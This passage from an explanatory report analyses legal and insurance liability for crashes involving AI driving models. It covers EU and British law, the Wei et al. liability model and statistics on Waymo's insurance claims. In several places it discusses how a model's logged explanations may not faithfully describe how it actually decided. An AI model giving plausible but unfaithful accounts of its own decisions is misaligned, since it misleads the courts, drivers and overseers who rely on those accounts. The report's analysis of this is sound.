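The last row of the table could greatly change the sum. If a mechanic's careless repair had also weakened the brakes, a Florida jury might assign the company a third of the fault, and she would have to collect the rest from the mechanic. Under the directive, only her own fault, not the mechanic's, could reduce what the company owed her. But European courts generally award much less for injuries than American juries do, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

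### What the logged sentence does for each side

The woman's lawyer could present "Crossing clear, continuing" as evidence that the model failed to detect her or misjudged the scene. The company could reply that the sentence had little influence on the path, citing the experiments in which deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text hardly moved the planned path on average. This might be true, but it would be an awkward defence for a company that had advertised a car that explains itself. It would also do little to refute the claim of a defect, because the planned trajectory did not include slowing down.

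If the log had instead read "pedestrian ahead, slowing" and the trajectory had been the same, the woman could use the log against the company by arguing that the system had registered her and still planned to drive on. The plaintiffs in Florida made similar use of the list of objects that the Tesla had detected.

Under the directive, a readable sentence in the model's log could also hurt the claimant's case. The company could argue that the log explains the decision, so proof is not excessively difficult and the presumption does not apply. If a court accepted this, she would be worse off than if the model had written nothing. She should answer that the sentence makes proof easier only if it faithfully describes how the model decided. She should add that the company can test this by replaying the moment with the text edited, and should have to disclose the results before relying on the sentence.

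The model's stated reason matters more if a human was supervising. If the screen showed "pedestrian ahead, slowing" and the driver trusted it, the message is evidence that the product misled the driver. If it showed "crossing clear" while the woman was in plain view, the company could say that an attentive driver would have noticed the mistake and braked.

### Required explanations or strict liability

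Lawyers and researchers disagree about how the law should respond to opaque systems. One approach is to require systems to explain their decisions so that courts can find out who was at fault. Wei and colleagues make a similar case for medicine, comparing an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains its diagnosis well enough for a doctor to check it.

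In their model of the Oracle, a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis bears the whole loss L. A doctor who accepts a wrong one bears only part of it, sL, because the manufacturer may share the blame. If the system is right with probability p, accepting its advice costs the doctor (1 − p)sL on average and rejecting it costs pL. Accepting is therefore cheaper whenever

p > s / (1 + s)

If the doctor would bear half the loss, s is ½ and the threshold is one third. The doctor would then do best, legally, by following a system that is wrong more often than right. Wei and colleagues regard this as a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves at the patient's expense. With the AI Colleague, the doctor can check the reasons, so the law can hold the doctor responsible for accepting a bad diagnosis. If the explanation does not match how the system reached its conclusion, responsibility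 returns to the manufacturer.

The model is only an analogy for driving, and its payoffs are assumed rather than measured. A doctor may have minutes to read an explanation, while a supervising driver has perhaps a second and a passenger in a driverless car has no duty to read anything. Still, the model's finding that explanations can move liability from the manufacturer to the user applies to both fields. Wei and colleagues present this as a reason for manufacturers to value explainability even above further gains in accuracy. For cars, it is a reason for caution, because a carmaker could fill a screen with sentences that no driver has time to check and then blame the driver for ignoring them.

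The other approach makes the company pay whether or not anyone can explain the decision. Its supporters can argue that this gives companies a reason to fix defects, as well as compensating victims. Suppose defects in a driving model cause 40 crashes a year, each with losses of €1 million, and a repair that would prevent them all costs €20 million. If victims can prove a defect in only 10 cases, the company pays €10 million a year and saves money in the first year by not making the repair. If it has to pay for all 40, it owes €40 million a year, so making the repair immediately saves money. Companies therefore have a financial incentive to build networks that nobody can read when victims must prove a defect from inside the network.

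The objection is that a company should not have to insure people against every crash. If the same cars are also involved in 60 crashes that no reasonable design could have prevented, liability for all 100 would cost €100 million. The extra €60 million would raise prices without preventing any crashes, and might keep some people in more dangerous cars. The Chamber of Commerce makes a similar argument about Tesla, though the Florida verdict required a defect and held Tesla liable for only a third of the losses. The EU directive also does not make companies pay for every crash, since the claimant must at least show that a defect is likely.

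Nobody yet knows how to guarantee faithful explanations, which is a more basic problem with requiring them. A law that demanded reasons today would mostly get explanations that sound plausible but may not be faithful. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, with its own disclosure duties, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Lawmakers could more usefully require what companies can already supply, such as the recorded inputs, the model version and a supervised replay.

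The cause would still matter under strict liability. The woman on the crossing would get her money sooner, as she would under a rule that an insurer must pay her first, but the carmaker could then try to recover the money from the company that supplied the model. Those two companies would have to argue about what the model did, though unlike her they would have the weights, records and engineers to investigate it.

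## Insurers: paying claims and pricing risk without an explanation

British law already requires an insurer to pay the victim first and lets it seek to recover the money from the carmaker afterwards. The victim doesn't have to explain why the model acted as it did, but the insurer may have to when it tries to recover the money. To set premiums, insurers need to know how often the cars crash and how much the claims cost, which they can measure without interpreting the model's reasoning.

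### Britain's two acts

Under Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, an insurer is liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself and someone suffers damage as a result. The scheme does not cover driver assistance. The legal scholar Goudkamp describes the insurer's liability as strict and notes that it has been in force since 21 April 2021, except in Northern Ireland. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2018), the owner must pay if the vehicle is uninsured, and the victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) explains that the government must publish a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves.

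If the woman on the crossing had been hit in Britain by a car on that list, the street camera footage and a record that the automated driving system was on would probably be enough for her claim. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes that a claimant must prove only that the vehicle "was at fault". The act itself asks whether the vehicle caused the accident, which should be easier to prove than fault.

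The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the government for making sure the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard similar to the reference drivers in the Santa Monica debate. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. If a robotaxi ran a red light, the government could therefore act without finding out whether the model, the map or a remote agent caused it.

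The act also provides for inspectors, whose main purpose under Part 3 is to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles. Establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose", as with the NTSB. Section 63 lets inspectors require people to hand over information, items or material, which would help when someone withholds records but not when the car never made them.

Much of the 2024 act is not yet operating. The provisions that came into force on 15 May 2026 mainly concern a permit scheme for automated passenger services and do not include those on inspectors (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). According to the law firm Shoosmiths, the government has been consulting on what skills and resources inspectors will need, and on how to balance openness against commercial interests. The inspectors appear not to have started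 work by early December 2026.

### The insurer's claim against the manufacturer

Once the insurer has paid, it can try to recover the money from anyone else who was liable for the accident. HSF Kramer points out that this claim depends on existing common law and product liability law. The insurer therefore has to prove carelessness or a defect, which the victim did not have to do. The presumptions in the new EU directive would have made this easier to prove, but they do not apply in Britain.

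An insurer can afford experts more easily than an injured pedestrian can, but it will consider whether suing the manufacturer is worth the cost. Suppose it has paid the woman £60,000 and has an even chance of recovering that from the manufacturer. Each side would spend £100,000 on lawyers and experts, and the loser would pay for both. The insurer would gain £60,000 if it won and lose £200,000 if it lost, so it would lose £70,000 on average by suing. If it had 50 such claims based on the same alleged defect, and could argue them together for the same legal costs, it would gain £1.4 million on average.

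These figures are invented, but they suggest that insurers will sue over patterns of similar claims and pay for isolated ones themselves. Perhaps nobody will then investigate why a model failed in an isolated crash.

Delay is another problem because, under the 2018 act, the insurer's right to recover begins when it settles with the victim, which may be years after the crash. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times. An insurer that might want a replay should ask the developer, as soon as the claim arrives, to preserve the model version and the recorded inputs.

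Some recovery disputes concern the car's software version, which an insurer can establish from records. According to a briefing by the law firm Kennedys (2018), an insurer may not have to pay an insured person whose accident resulted from a prohibited software change or a missed safety-critical update, depending partly on what the person knew. The insurer still has to show that the change or missed update caused the accident.

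With a robotaxi, the company that developed the software may also be the insurer's customer, so there may be no separate manufacturer to sue. In that case, the insurer's main remedy is to charge more for the next policy.

### Waymo's claims over 25 million miles

An insurer can set that price using the frequency of past claims. The main study of this kind for driverless cars is by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. According to Waymo (2024), the study used liability claims as a proxy for collisions in which the insured car was at fault. The baseline for human drivers came from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

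*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the number of claims behind the percentages. The cars had driven 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

| Type of claim | Claims against Waymo | Reduction compared with all human drivers | Reduction compared with human drivers in the latest cars |
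|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% | 90% |

These percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. The difference is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. If we treat the human baseline as exact, two injury claims are compatible with a true reduction of about 71% to 99%.

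Waymo was both the subject of the study and a partner in it. The study used Waymo's own claims and mileage data, and one of its authors, Scanlon, also worked on the company's crash simulations. Because the baseline came from Swiss Re, the study is more credible than one in which a company chooses its own comparison figures. But an outsider would need data from both companies to repeat the calculation.

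People file insurance claims more often than police reports, and the reporting standards for claims are more consistent, according to Insurance Journal (2023). But claims leave out many crashes in which the car was hit but not at fault. Jang compares the 0.43 claims per million miles in the Swiss Re study with about 5.4 crashes per million miles in Waymo's later reports to NHTSA, which cover crashes regardless of fault.

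A low claims rate can have causes other than good driving. A company with video from every side of the car can defeat weak claims that a human driver might have to settle. An empty car has no passengers to injure, and 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' crash sample were empty.

Claims also leave out near-misses. Waymo knew of no collisions when it recalled its software over the school bus incidents, so an insurer looking only at injury and damage claims would probably have missed the problem.

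No newer claims study of Waymo appears to have been published by early December 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports newer company figures, but these are for crashes, not claims.

### What zero claims can hide

Waymo and Swiss Re's first study, in 2023, covered only 3.8 million miles and found a 100% reduction in injury claims. In other words, there had been none. The 3/n limit from the school bus cases shows how little that establishes. If claims occur independently at a rate of r per million miles, the chance of having none in n million miles is e^(−rn). The limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

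e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

With n = 3.8, the upper bound is about 0.8 claims per million miles. The human rate implied by the later study is about 1 per million, so zero claims were compatible with a reduction of only about 20%. The later study, with over six times as many miles, supports a much larger reduction, but not one of 100%.

Deaths are rarer, so ruling out a high rate takes far more driving. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles through 2024. The upper bound on the fatal crash rate is therefore 3/50, or 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of about 0.022. Those miles could not show whether Waymo's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Bringing the upper bound down to the human rate would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

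An average can also hide a weakness with one kind of road user. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars crashed much less than human drivers overall, but that the cars' rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. That figure comes from only three crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 269% above it.

Rare, very large payments may affect an insurer's prices more than ordinary claims do. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that insurers have begun to price robotaxi cover by distance. At 0.43 claims per million miles and an assumed average of $30,000 per claim, ordinary claims would cost 1.3 cents a mile. One payment of $19.5 million, the compensation awarded to Benavides' estate, every 100 million miles would add 19.5 cents a mile. The price would then depend mainly on an event that would probably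 not have occurred in the 25.3 million miles covered by the Swiss Re study.

### When an update changes the driver

Past claims are a good guide to future ones only if the insured risk stays much the same. Human drivers as a group change slowly, but Jang points out that a software release can abruptly change how a whole fleet drives. For example, an insurer that set its price the day before Waymo's August 2025 release would have had no record of the school bus fault.

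When a group of drivers or vehicles has a short record, insurers usually combine its own rate with a wider average:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, with Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the distance driven. K is larger when the results are noisy and smaller when the groups really differ from each other. Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, and the results imply a K of about 56 million miles. Phoenix, with 46.6 million miles, has a Z of 0.46. Austin, with 7.3 million, has a Z of only 0.12, so its estimated rate is 6.1 crashes per million miles, close to the average of 5.6, even though its own rate is 10.2.

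If an insurer treated a new release as a new driver, it would have an even shorter record to use. After 5 million miles, with the same K, Z would be 0.08, so 92% of the estimate would come from the wider average. The insurer would also be slow to detect a change in risk from claims. At the rate in the Swiss Re study, 5 million miles produce about two claims. A release that doubled the risk would produce about four, but there would be about a 17% chance of four or more even if the risk had not changed. Waymo's cars now cover 5 million miles in about two weeks, so another release could be on the road before the insurer had enough claims to judge the last one.

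Public crash reports are of little help here. Jang found only three software versions in them, and one label covered about 99% of the crashes. The August release and the November fix both fell within the period studied, so insurers cannot use that label to tell cars with the school bus fault from repaired ones.

Jang's predictions for new cities show how much the software version can matter. The estimate for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.14 to 8.3. The central estimate is less than half the rate in Phoenix, which has the lowest rate of the four cities. But the published formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version, which is roughly a factor of six for the main version in Jang's model. Including it would raise the Boston estimate to about 7, close to San Francisco's rate. The factor of six is doubtful, because Waymo does not publish how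 far its cars drove on each version.

Insurers already have to make such judgements. *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets* (Herger, 2026) reports that the German insurer Allianz is working with Waymo in Europe, where it will have to decide how far Waymo's American experience applies to European streets.

### What insurers ask for

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American association of insurers, wants credible data on how often losses occur, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost. NAMIC says insurers still need this data before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

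Teoh and colleagues, whose institute is funded by insurers, want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, since only Waymo publishes enough to calculate a crash rate. They also want crash reports to show whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control immediately before impact, which NHTSA's 30-second window does not establish. They would bar companies from redacting a whole narrative, as Tesla usually does. Jang adds that mileage and claims data for each software update would let insurers estimate how much the update had changed the risk.

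Companies could supply nearly all of this without explaining how their models work. The exception is the cause of each claim, and knowing it can change the price. Suppose a fleet had 20 claims last year, and engineers traced six of them to a fault that a later release fixed. If tests confirmed the fix, the insurer could expect about 14 claims over the same distance this year. Without knowing what caused those six, the insurer would have to keep charging for 20 until the cars had driven far enough to show an improvement.
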